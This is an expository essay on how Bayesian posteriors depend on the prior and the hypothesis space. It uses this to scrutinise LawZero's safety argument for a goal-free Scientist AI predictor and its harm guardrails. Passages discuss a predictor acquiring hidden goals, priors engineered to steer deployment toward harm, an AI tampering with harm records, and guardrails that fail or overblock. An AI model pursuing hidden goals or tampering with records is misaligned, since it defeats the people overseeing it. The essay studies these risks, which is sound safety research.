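# How the correct Bayesian posterior depends on the prior and the model

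## The Bayesian posterior and the argument from a unique optimum

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty that statisticians use to estimate quantities, compare theories and make forecasts. A person or a program assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule as observations come in. The rule is a theorem of probability, but two of its inputs do not come from the observations. Someone has to choose which hypotheses to consider and how probable each one is at the start. Two careful people with the same data can therefore reach different answers without either making a mistake.

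LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI system called Scientist AI that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. Its researchers argue that the system would be safe partly because its training has a single best outcome, the Bayesian answer to every question, which leaves it no room to pick answers for their effects. That single best outcome exists only once someone has supplied a prior and a model.

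### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a certain automated action causes harm, and she entertains two possibilities: 10% of the time, or 1% of the time. These two make up her *hypothesis space*, the set of models to which she gives any probability at all. Her *prior*, $P_0(h)$, is the probability she gives to each hypothesis $h$ before she takes the data into account; say one half each. She then watches 20 trials and sees no harm. The *likelihood*, $P(D \mid h)$, is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data $D$. For the 10% hypothesis it is $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, and for the 1% hypothesis it is $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82. The *posterior* is the probability of a hypothesis after she conditions the prior on the data, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

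$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P_0(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P_0(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

The probability of the 10% hypothesis falls from one half to about 0.13. To forecast the next trial, the engineer averages the two harm rates, weighted by their new probabilities, and gets about 2.2%. This forecast is also a posterior, since it is the probability of an answer given the data.

That forecast depends on both her prior and her choice of hypotheses. If her prior had favored the higher rate nine to one, the same 20 trials would have given her a forecast of about 6%. No prior over these two hypotheses could bring the forecast below 1%, because neither hypothesis allows a lower rate.

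*Realizability* is the assumption that some model $h$ in the hypothesis space exactly matches the distribution $P^*$ that generates the data, so that $P(\cdot \mid h) = P^*$. Under *misspecification*, every model in the space is false. If the true harm rate is 3%, the engineer's space is misspecified because both of its values are wrong. As she watches more trials, her estimate of the rate may pass through 3%, but it will settle on one of those two values.

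### Why a forecast has one best value

The argument for Scientist AI also needs a way to score forecasts. *Log loss* is the penalty $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave harm a 5% chance pays about 3.0 if harm occurs and about 0.05 if it does not. *KL divergence* is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with one distribution, $q$, when another, $p$, is true:

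$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

$D(p \,\|\, q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The expected log loss of a forecast $q$ is $D(p \,\|\, q)$ plus an unavoidable term that depends only on $p$. A forecaster therefore achieves the lowest expected loss, as judged by $p$, only by reporting $p$.

The result holds for every $p$, so a forecaster whose probabilities are badly wrong still has a unique report that is best according to those probabilities.

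### From one optimum to no hidden goals

The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its probability that $y$ is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the safety argument. The Predictor is still a design, and the paper gives requirements for its training but leaves several of the algorithms to later work.

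The first step, contextualization, records most text in the data as "source S claimed X", with the date and venue. It uses the plain form "X is true" only for direct measurements, executed computations and proofs. The truth of a claimed X is then an unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the records together.

The hypotheses are causal models. Each is a program that specifies, for an enormous stock of true-or-false statements, how the truth of one depends on the truth of others and on chance. A prior $P_0$ gives every such program some positive probability. Conditioning it on the fixed dataset $D_n$, which holds $n$ records, yields the posterior

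$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

and with it a probability for each statement in each context, provided that $P_0$ does not rule out the context and the data together.

Training lowers an objective $J$, which measures how far a Predictor is from its target. The argument depends on a requirement that Bengio and colleagues place on this objective: $J(P_n) = 0$ for the posterior $P_n$, and $J(Q) > 0$ for every other $Q$. A Predictor can therefore reach zero only by matching the posterior on every query in the permitted family. They do not prescribe a formula for $J$. A weighted sum of KL divergences, with one positively weighted term per query, would meet the requirement, because each term is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on that query.

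They call this target honest because it has "no separate reporting policy or downstream objective". A human expert may believe that a drug is risky but tell a patient that it is safe because of how the patient might react to the truth. The posterior involves no such decision about what to report, since its answer to a query is the posterior probability itself. An answer can be honest in this sense and still be wrong.

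*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, describes a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. Holding a goal requires a choice between that goal and its alternatives, and a Predictor at the minimum of $J$ has no such choice because only one answer to each query is admissible. A Predictor that raised a forecast to bring about some event would have to leave the minimum, and its loss would be higher. The 2026 paper adds a condition on the training process, consequence-invariance, which forbids training from favouring one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent.

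Actual training will stop short of the minimum, so the main theorem concerns imperfect Predictors. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one by the product of two quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product $R_{\text{shell}} C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and training does not reward that coordination. But their definition of "dangerous" uses $P_n$ itself to measure the harm that a Predictor would add, so it barely counts a hazard that $P_n$ wrongly treats as negligible.

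### The concessions in the 2026 paper

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that the posterior $P_n$ "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". They distinguish it from $P^*$, the unknown distribution that generates the data, and state the safety guarantee relative to $P_n$. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior without making the posterior itself more accurate.

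According to the paper, whether $P_n$ recognizes the relevant hazards is a separate question that the theorems do not settle. The safety case still needs a favourable answer, so the paper assumes one. This assumption, called guardrail adequacy, is that even if the Predictor matched the posterior perfectly, deploying it behind a safety filter would add no more than a set amount to the odds of harm. A simpler result in the appendix, for the limit of unlimited computing power, rests on the same assumption.

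They also require realizability, meaning that at least one causal model in the space reproduces $P^*$ exactly, and they support this by pointing to the generality of natural language, mathematics and code. The prior is "intended to be broad and epistemically neutral", and their example is a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. The formal definition is much weaker. It requires only that every causal model has positive probability and that the variables representing chance are independent, and a heavily slanted prior can satisfy both conditions. Neutrality appears instead in a remark and in the list of key assumptions, which states that the prior and the dataset should be purely epistemic inputs.

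Somebody might also engineer the prior, or the collection of data, so that the posterior itself steers deployment towards harm. The Predictor could then hit its target exactly, and the outcome would still be the one the engineer wanted. Bengio and colleagues name this as a separate concern, which their theorems do not address. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise presents the formal case as one that rests on assumptions and concerns one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

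### The 2025 version

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave a shorter version of the argument a year earlier. It holds that every query has a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)". It argues that at the optimum of training, the system can give only that answer, so it cannot substitute one meant to influence the world. If several answers were equally good, a hidden process could choose among them without penalty.

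The optimum is not unique when a question presupposes something impossible. The conditional probability of $y$ given $x$ is the probability of $x$ and $y$ together divided by the probability of $x$. If $x$ is impossible, both numbers are zero, the ratio is undefined, and any answer satisfies the training objective. The proposed remedy is a filter that rejects questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. The same gap remains in the 2026 paper, which requires the context and the data to have positive prior probability.

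The 2025 paper also shows where the prior would enter in practice. Nobody can compute the posterior over so many theories directly, so the paper suggests methods such as GFlowNets, which train a neural network to sample objects in proportion to a given score. For a theory, the score is its prior probability times its likelihood. The training loss is zero exactly when the network samples in the right proportions. Training doesn't require knowing the posterior in advance, but it does require a prior, because the prior is a factor in the score. The paper proposes a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write a theory down "in some chosen language". It calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open.

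The main adjective changes from "correct" in the earlier paper to "honest" in the later one. "Honest" is better because readers can easily take "correct" to mean "true", despite the parenthesis about the world model. A probability can be the only correct one given a prior and still differ greatly from how often the event occurs.

### Twenty trials without harm

A calculation shows how far apart two such probabilities can be. The engineer again observes 20 harmless trials, but the hypothesis space now contains every harm rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so realizability holds as long as the trials are independent and share one rate. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. Beta($a$, $b$) has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. The likelihood of 20 harmless trials is $(1-\theta)^{20}$, so the posterior is Beta($a$, $b+20$). Its mean,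 $a/(a+b+20)$, is the forecast probability of harm on the next trial.

One analyst starts with Beta(1, 1), under which all harm rates are equally probable. After the 20 harmless trials, her forecast is 1/22, about 4.5%. Another has seen similar actions go wrong roughly once in a hundred uses and starts with Beta(1, 99). His forecast is 1/120, about 0.8%. His prior is equivalent to hers updated on 98 harmless trials, which is why it has so much influence compared with the 20 real ones.

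Both pass their forecasts to a guardrail, a filter that blocks an action when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues proposed this use of Scientist AI in 2025. The threshold can matter a great deal. In the simulations of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a guardrail that relied on the posterior forecast prevented all deaths of the simulated agent when the threshold was small and allowed frequent deaths when it was larger. The threshold in this example is 1%.

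| Prior | Forecast before the trials | Forecast after 20 harmless trials | Guardrail at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | blocks |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.83% | permits |
| Half weight on each | 25.5% | 1.03% | blocks |
| 40% on Beta(1, 1), 60% on Beta(1, 99) | 20.6% | 0.97% | permits |

The analysts agree on the data, the likelihood and the hypothesis space, and each forecast is the unique optimum for its prior. Under the first analyst's posterior, reporting 1/120 instead of 1/22 raises expected log loss by about 0.041. Under the second's, reporting 1/22 instead of 1/120 raises it by about 0.024. Training towards either posterior would therefore penalize the other analyst's answer as an error.

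A cautious designer could average over both priors, as in the last two rows of the table, but a weighted average of priors is itself a prior. In this case, the decision depends on whether the second prior gets 50% or 60% of the weight.

The result does not depend on using a plain probability threshold. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and blocks the answer if release raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Suppose the same two forecasts describe the risk after release, and the risk after withholding is 0.5% under either prior. Release then multiplies the odds of harm by about 9.5 for the first analyst and by about 1.7 for the second. A guardrail that blocks when the odds at least double would block the answer under the first analyst's prior but release it under the second's.

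### Where the freedom goes

A defender of the argument can accept all of this. The worry was that a trained network would acquire goals that nobody gave it and use any leeway in its answers to pursue them. If the designers fix the prior before training and the objective has a single minimum, their choice determines which of the two forecasts the network should give. They can write down and defend that choice, and others can hold them to account for it. This is an improvement over a system whose preferences emerge unseen during training.

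However, an example from Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero makes the gain harder to assess. They say that a classifier trained with ordinary log loss is not goal-directed, whereas one that artificially puts double weight on one class does have a preference. If the second analyst counts the loss on harmful outcomes twice, his best forecast doubles the odds of harm from 1:119 to 2:119, a probability of 2/121, or about 1.7%, and the guardrail now blocks. By their definition, he has built in a preference. But an analyst who uses plain log loss and starts from a Beta(2, 99) prior also arrives at 2/121 after the same 20 trials, and her forecast is an honest posterior in the sense of the 2026 paper. The two forecasts are identical, and each is the unique optimum for its prior and loss. This leaves open whether such uniqueness removes the freedom to favour one outcome over another or moves that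 freedom into the choice of prior and loss.

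## When data overcome the prior and when they do not

The standard Bayesian reply to the complaint that priors are arbitrary is that the prior stops mattering with enough data. For example, suppose the true harm rate is 3% and the two analysts with the 1% guardrail keep watching the same trials. After 1,000 trials with 30 harms, the analyst who started from Beta(1, 1) forecasts 3.1% and the one who started from Beta(1, 99) forecasts 2.8%. After 10,000 trials with 300 harms, they forecast 3.01% and 2.98%, and both guardrails block the action.

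When the only unknown is a single rate, a theorem gives conditions under which enough data overcome the prior. More complex models need further conditions, and some priors that working statisticians have proposed do not meet them.

### Consistency for almost every truth

*Posterior consistency* means that, as data accumulate, the posterior probability of every neighborhood of the true hypothesis, however small, tends to 1. Joseph Doob published the first general result in 1949, with little more than an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a detailed proof. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution $P_\theta$, and that different values of $\theta$ give different distributions. Then, under a mild technical condition, the posterior is consistent at every $\theta$ outside some set that has prior probability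 zero.

The proof treats $\theta$ as a draw from the analyst's prior and the data as generated from $P_\theta$. Her probability for any set of hypotheses is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Bounded martingales converge, so her probability approaches the one she would assign after seeing the whole infinite sequence. Long-run frequencies in that sequence determine $P_\theta$, which determines $\theta$, so the limit is 1 if the set contains the true $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

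The exceptional set is a problem because the prior itself determines which sets are negligible. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme example of a prior that puts all its probability on $\theta = 0$. The theorem applies, but the agent never learns any other value. Miller replies that this is a poor choice of prior. With finitely many real parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has zero volume. He grants, however, that nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular hypothesis is in the set, and that the set can be very large when $\theta$ has infinitely many dimensions.

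Doob's theorem also assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) includes a case where the observations are independent but have different distributions, and a theorem of Doob's type fails.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked when two people with different priors come to agree. Let $P$ and $Q$ be their probabilities for the whole sequence of observations. $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$ if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. In that case, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem, their forecasts for the entire remaining future merge with $Q$-probability 1, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If $P$ and $Q$ assign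 probability zero to exactly the same events, both people are certain that their forecasts will merge. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

The two Beta analysts meet this condition with each other, but neither meets it with the engineer who considered only harm rates of 10% and 1%. She is certain that the long-run frequency of harm will be exactly 10% or exactly 1%, while the Beta analysts give that event probability zero, however many trials they observe. Yet if the rate is 10%, her forecasts and theirs for the next trial all approach 10%.

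Diaconis and Freedman (1986) show in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that, under regularity conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when anyone with a different prior is sure that the two priors' forecasts will eventually become indistinguishable in this weaker sense. A subjective Bayesian who rejects talk of a "true" parameter therefore still has a reason to care about consistency.

Neither kind of merging guarantees that the shared forecast is right. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, on its Bayesian reading, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. The theorem gives no assurance to two people who both rule out what actually happens.

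### A limit on total error

Another result holds at every sample size and needs no assumption of independence. Suppose some model $h^*$ in the hypothesis space is exactly right and has prior weight $w$. The Bayesian's probability for the data is a weighted average over all the models, which mathematicians call a mixture:

$$M(D) = \sum_h P_0(h)\,P(D \mid h) \;\ge\; w\,P(D \mid h^*)$$

The inequality holds because $w\,P(D \mid h^*)$ is one term of the sum and no term is negative. Taking negative logarithms gives

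$$-\ln M(D) \;\le\; -\ln P(D \mid h^*) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

Log loss adds up over observations, so the left side is the total loss of the Bayesian's successive forecasts, and $-\ln P(D \mid h^*)$ is the total loss of a forecaster who knew the true model from the start. The Bayesian's total exceeds the other forecaster's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence. For $w = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the limit is 13.9 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms).

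The expected total excess loss is at most 13.9 nats, so the average excess per forecast must shrink towards zero as forecasts accumulate. The expected number of forecasts whose KL divergence from the true model's forecast exceeds 0.1 nats is at most 139. But the errors can come at any time, and a few of them can be large. A forecast of 1% for an event that the true model treats as certain adds 4.6 nats of loss, so three such errors fit within the limit.

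The bound also permits a single, much worse error. Suppose there are only two models, the true one with a prior weight of one in a million and a rival with the rest. They agree about every ordinary situation but disagree about one that has not yet arisen, such as an agent's first use of a new tool, where the true model predicts certain harm and the rival predicts none. Ordinary data leave the odds between them unchanged, so the forecast probability of harm is still one in a million when the situation arises, whether that is after ten observations or ten billion. A guardrail that blocks actions with at least a 1% chance of harm would allow this one. The harm then adds 13.8 nats of log loss, the most the bound allows, and rules out the rival, so every later forecast matches the true model's. The bound still holds because log loss does not depend on how much damage an error does.

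The allowance can also be enormous under a prior that favors short descriptions. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio suggests a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits. A causal model of the world would need far more than twenty bits. A one-megabyte program has a prior weight of roughly $2^{-8{,}000{,}000}$, which makes the allowance about 5.5 million nats.

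### How a posterior can miss a truth that the prior covers

When the hypotheses form a continuum, the prior usually gives the true one zero probability, so $w = 0$ and the limit on total error is infinite. A prior can still cover the truth in a weaker sense, by giving positive probability to every neighborhood of it.

When there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, this weaker sense is enough. Freedman (1963) proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* that the posterior is then consistent at exactly the distributions that the prior covers. He also proved that this result fails when observations can take infinitely many values. For any wrong distribution, there is a prior that covers the truth but whose posterior converges to that wrong distribution. In one example, the data come from a geometric distribution on the positive integers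 with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to the one with parameter 3/4. Under the usual convention, this means the Bayesian becomes certain that the number 1 has probability 3/4, when its true probability is 1/4.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Half the prior goes on the wrong geometric distribution, and the other half is spread over truncated copies of the true one. Copy $j$ gives probability zero to every number above $j$ and rescales the rest. The copies get arbitrarily close to the truth as $j$ grows, so the prior covers it. But a number above $j$ eventually appears and rules out copy $j$, so only copies with larger and larger $j$ remain. If the prior weights fall fast enough, for instance in proportion to $e^{-e^j}$, the remaining copies have too little prior weight for their better fit to make up the difference. The wrong geometric distribution gives every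 number some probability, so no observation rules it out. Its posterior probability approaches 1, even though its log likelihood falls behind the truth's by about 2.2 nats per observation on average.

Freedman traces the problem to the tails. A finite sample contains information about only finitely many values, but the hypotheses concern infinitely many, so a prior that strongly favors certain hypotheses about the rest can determine the outcome.

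Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually respond that nobody would ever use such a prior. Their 1986 paper therefore studies a kind of prior that a statistician had proposed. Each measurement is an unknown center plus a random error, and the errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric about zero. The analyst gives the center a normal prior and the error distribution a symmetrized Dirichlet prior, a common way to spread probability over unknown distributions around an initial guess. The initial guess here is the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

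In the counterexample, the true errors have a smooth density with its highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side. If the true center is zero, the Bayesian estimate in large samples is close to some nonzero value $\gamma$ about half the time and close to $-\gamma$ the other half. As data accumulate, it keeps moving between these values and does not converge. The average or median of the measurements would converge to the true center.

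The estimate goes wrong because, for error densities like this one, it behaves as though the analyst had assumed Cauchy errors. Suppose the errors took only the values $-2$ and $+2$. The expected log likelihood under the Cauchy assumption would then peak near $-1.73$ and $+1.73$ and dip at the true center. Diaconis and Freedman obtain their density by smoothing a two-point distribution like this.

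Small, reasonable-looking changes to a prior can have the same effect. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that mixing a consistent prior on distributions over the integers with a point mass on one distribution can produce an inconsistent prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, study a response that depends on an unlimited list of yes-or-no attributes, using a prior that mixes models based on only the first $k$ attributes. The posterior is consistent for every possible relationship between the attributes and the response when the priors within those models are normal, but usually inconsistent when they are flat.

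In 1965 Freedman showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense. The consistent pairs of a truth and a prior form a *meager* set among all such pairs, the topological counterpart of a set of probability zero. This is compatible with Doob's theorem, in which the exceptional set has probability zero under the prior itself. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

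### The condition that restores consistency

Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, thinks the conclusion that many statisticians drew, that Bayesian methods were unfit for such problems, went too far. In his view, Freedman's result shows only that Doob's theorem lacks a condition, and Lorraine Schwartz had already found one. As Kleijn states the theorem from Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, the prior $P_0$ must give positive probability to the models within any KL divergence $\delta > 0$ of the truth $P^*$:

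$$P_0\big(\{P : D(P^* \,\|\, P) < \delta\}\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0$$

There must also be statistical tests that separate the truth from all models outside a given neighborhood of it, with error rates that go to zero. The posterior probability of that neighborhood then tends to 1.

The prior made of truncated copies violates the first requirement. Each copy gives probability zero to numbers that occur, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, even when the two distributions look almost identical.

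The argument behind the $\ln(1/w)$ limit helps explain why KL divergence is the relevant distance. If the models within KL divergence $\delta$ of the truth have total prior weight $w_\delta$, the expected excess log loss over $n$ observations is at most $\ln(1/w_\delta) + n\delta$. Divided by $n$, this bound approaches $\delta$ as $n$ grows, and Schwartz's condition allows any $\delta > 0$. The expected excess loss per observation therefore approaches zero, even if the prior gives the exact truth no weight.

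Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of data that fall in an interval of known width and unknown position. Shifting the interval at all makes the KL divergence infinite, so no prior satisfies the condition, but the posterior is still consistent.

### A countable set of programs

The prior in the 2026 paper on Scientist AI avoids these failures because it gives every program positive weight. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so there are countably many of them and their positive weights can add up to 1. Doob's exceptional set is therefore empty, because any set that contains a program has positive probability. Schwartz's condition on the prior also holds, since the true program has positive weight and a KL divergence of zero from itself.

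Even a tiny prior weight on the truth can make an inconsistent posterior consistent. Take the prior whose posterior converged to the wrong geometric distribution, and give the true distribution a weight of $2^{-20}$. Its log weight starts about 13 nats below that of the wrong distribution and gains 2.2 nats on it per observation on average, so the two should be equal after about six observations. Schwartz gives an example in which the same repair works. A parameter $\theta$ lies between 1 and 2, and the observations are uniform on $[0, 1)$ if $\theta = 1$ and on $[0, 2/\theta)$ otherwise. With a uniform prior and a true value of 1, the Bayesian estimate converges to 2. Putting any positive prior weight on the single value 1 makes the estimate consistent.

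The guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the prior puts positive weight on the exact truth. A countable list of hypotheses, each with positive weight, is not enough, because the wrong geometric distribution and the truncated copies form such a list. If no program reproduces the process exactly, the guarantee no longer holds, unless there are programs arbitrarily close to the process in KL divergence and Schwartz's theorem applies.

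### What the data can never settle

These consistency theorems also require different hypotheses to predict different data. An *unidentified quantity* is one about which models that fit all possible data equally well can still disagree. To see what happens to it, split each hypothesis into two parts: $\phi$, which fixes the probability of every possible dataset, and $\lambda$, which has no effect on the data once $\phi$ is given. Then $P(D \mid \phi, \lambda) = P(D \mid \phi)$, and Bayes' rule gives

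$$P(\lambda \mid \phi, D) = \frac{P_0(\lambda \mid \phi)\,P(D \mid \phi)}{\sum_{\lambda'} P_0(\lambda' \mid \phi)\,P(D \mid \phi)} = P_0(\lambda \mid \phi)$$

The likelihood cancels, so data can shift beliefs about $\lambda$ only indirectly, by shifting beliefs about $\phi$. The econometrician Dale Poirier examined this kind of revision in 1998. Once the data have determined $\phi$, more evidence of the same kind cannot change beliefs about $\lambda$, which remain equal to the prior for $\lambda$ given that value of $\phi$.

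Suppose the engineer sees only an incident log, which records harm in 0.5% of millions of trials. Either the log is complete, or it records only one harm in ten and the real rate is 5%. One analyst gives the complete log a probability of 90% whatever the recorded rate, and forecasts a real harm rate of 0.95%. Another gives it 50% and forecasts 2.75%. A 1% guardrail therefore permits the action under the first forecast and blocks it under the second, and a million more entries will not change that. The analysts' forecasts of future log entries are identical and have no remaining error, so their opinions have merged in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins.

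Often the data do narrow the possibilities. If the log might miss any fraction of harms but contains no false reports, a recorded rate of 0.5% puts the real rate somewhere between 0.5% and 100%. Econometricians call such a quantity *partially identified*. The data determine the range, and the conditional prior determines how probability is spread within it. Similarly, rival causal models can fit the same observations but imply different effects of an action.

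### A cautious estimate of harm

A guardrail can use the highest forecast from the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, instead of averaging over them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* motivates this rule with a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The average of their forecasts can be too low if the correct expert is in the minority, but the highest forecast is always at least as high as the correct one. In the incident-log example, this rule gives 5% for both analysts, so both guardrails block the action.

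For independent observations from one fixed distribution, the paper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product. If the theories are distinct and countable, and the true one has positive prior weight, then beyond some sample size the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is at least as high as the true harm probability. This is because the true theory by then has the largest posterior, so another theory can match its product only by predicting at least as much harm. The theorem doesn't give the sample size required.

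Real data are rarely independent and identically distributed, and a second set of bounds drops that assumption. These bounds use the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never increases in expectation. As a result, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta w$, where $w$ is again its prior weight. A guardrail can then take the highest harm forecast among all theories whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, this maximum never falls below the true harm probability.

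To use this guarantee, a designer needs a lower bound on the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified. With $w = 2^{-20}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the guardrail has to take account of some extremely improbable theories, many of which may predict harm from harmless actions. The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem.

Its experiment shows the trade-off. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an unknown vector of ten binary digits determines their average rewards. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and kills the agent. The prior is uniform over the 1,024 possible vectors. Across 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low, while one with $\alpha$ near 1 rarely intervened and the agent often died. With intermediate values,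 the results resembled those of the plain posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Even a guardrail that used the true harm probabilities allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 steps dies in about 93% of episodes.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers compared the cautious estimate with the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough in at least a fraction $1 - \alpha/w$ of cases, which is informative here only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. For larger $\alpha$, the estimate was high enough much more often than guaranteed. But this good overall result came from the less dangerous actions. Among actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually produced an underestimate.

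The paper also discusses a version of the incident-log problem in which harm is what actually happens under one theory and what the system records under another. As long as the records are accurate, the odds between these theories stay at their prior value. A small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both under consideration until the first recording failure. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt. An average over the theories would depend on their prior odds.

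All of these bounds require $w > 0$. If the true theory has no prior weight, the floor $\delta w$ is zero and no positive $\alpha$ is small enough. The paper illustrates this case with a fair coin and a prior split evenly between two biased coins that land heads with probability $p$ and $1 - p$. If $p$ is 0.9, a lead of three heads puts the odds at 729 to 1 for the first theory, and a lead of three tails puts them at 729 to 1 for the second. The posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each of these wrong theories infinitely often.

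In a 2024 essay, Bengio identifies missing hypotheses as the most serious danger in training a network to approximate the posterior. If the network gives almost no probability to a plausible theory, its samples will almost never contain that theory, and the omission goes unnoticed. He proposes searching for hypotheses in a more exploratory way and including every theory in the scientific literature. This can help when the network gives too little probability to a theory that the exact posterior favors. But if a theory has zero prior probability, its exact posterior probability is also zero, so even a perfectly trained network would give it none.

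## Priors chosen by rule: Jeffreys, reference and maximum-entropy priors

When data cannot overcome the prior, the analyst has to justify the prior. One justification is that it was chosen by a rule, so anyone who applied the rule to the same model would get the same prior. Statisticians who look for such rules call their approach objective Bayes. The rules work well for a single unknown rate or average but have problems when there are many unknowns, and most of them do not apply to an open-ended set of theories.

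### Indifference and the choice of scale

The oldest rule, the principle of indifference, gives all possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to an unknown proportion and gave every value between 0 and 1 the same density. The rule is clear enough for the six faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity the result depends on the scale of measurement.

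The analyst who started from Beta(1, 1) follows Laplace, since her prior is flat over the harm rate $\theta$. Suppose a colleague plans operations of 99 uses each and thinks in terms of $\varphi = 1-(1-\theta)^{99}$, the probability that an operation causes harm at least once. He has no reason to favor any value of $\varphi$, so he makes his prior flat over $\varphi$. The change-of-variable rule for densities then gives his prior for $\theta$:

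$$p(\theta) = 1 \cdot \left|\frac{d\varphi}{d\theta}\right| = 99\,(1-\theta)^{98}$$

This is Beta(1, 99), the prior that the other analyst based on experience with similar actions. Indifference can therefore justify both priors that led to opposite decisions after 20 trials. The Beta(1, 1) analyst is far from indifferent about $\varphi$, because she is 99.3% sure that it exceeds one half.

In 1889, Joseph Bertrand published a geometric version of the problem involving a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if its endpoints are uniform on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the center is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc.

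### Jeffreys' rule

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer on every scale. As Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, recount, one of his examples was the charge of the electron: some methods measure $e$ and others $e^2$, and a physicist's prior should not depend on which method the laboratory uses. His general rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the log likelihood responds to a small change in the parameter:

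$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)}, \qquad I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P(x \mid \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

To see why the scale drops out, let $\varphi$ be any smooth one-to-one function of $\theta$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to $\varphi$ is its derivative with respect to $\theta$ times $d\theta/d\varphi$. Squaring and averaging give $I(\varphi) = I(\theta)\,(d\theta/d\varphi)^2$, and so

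$$\sqrt{I(\varphi)} = \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

Densities transform in exactly this way. Two analysts who apply the rule on different scales therefore end up with the same distribution.

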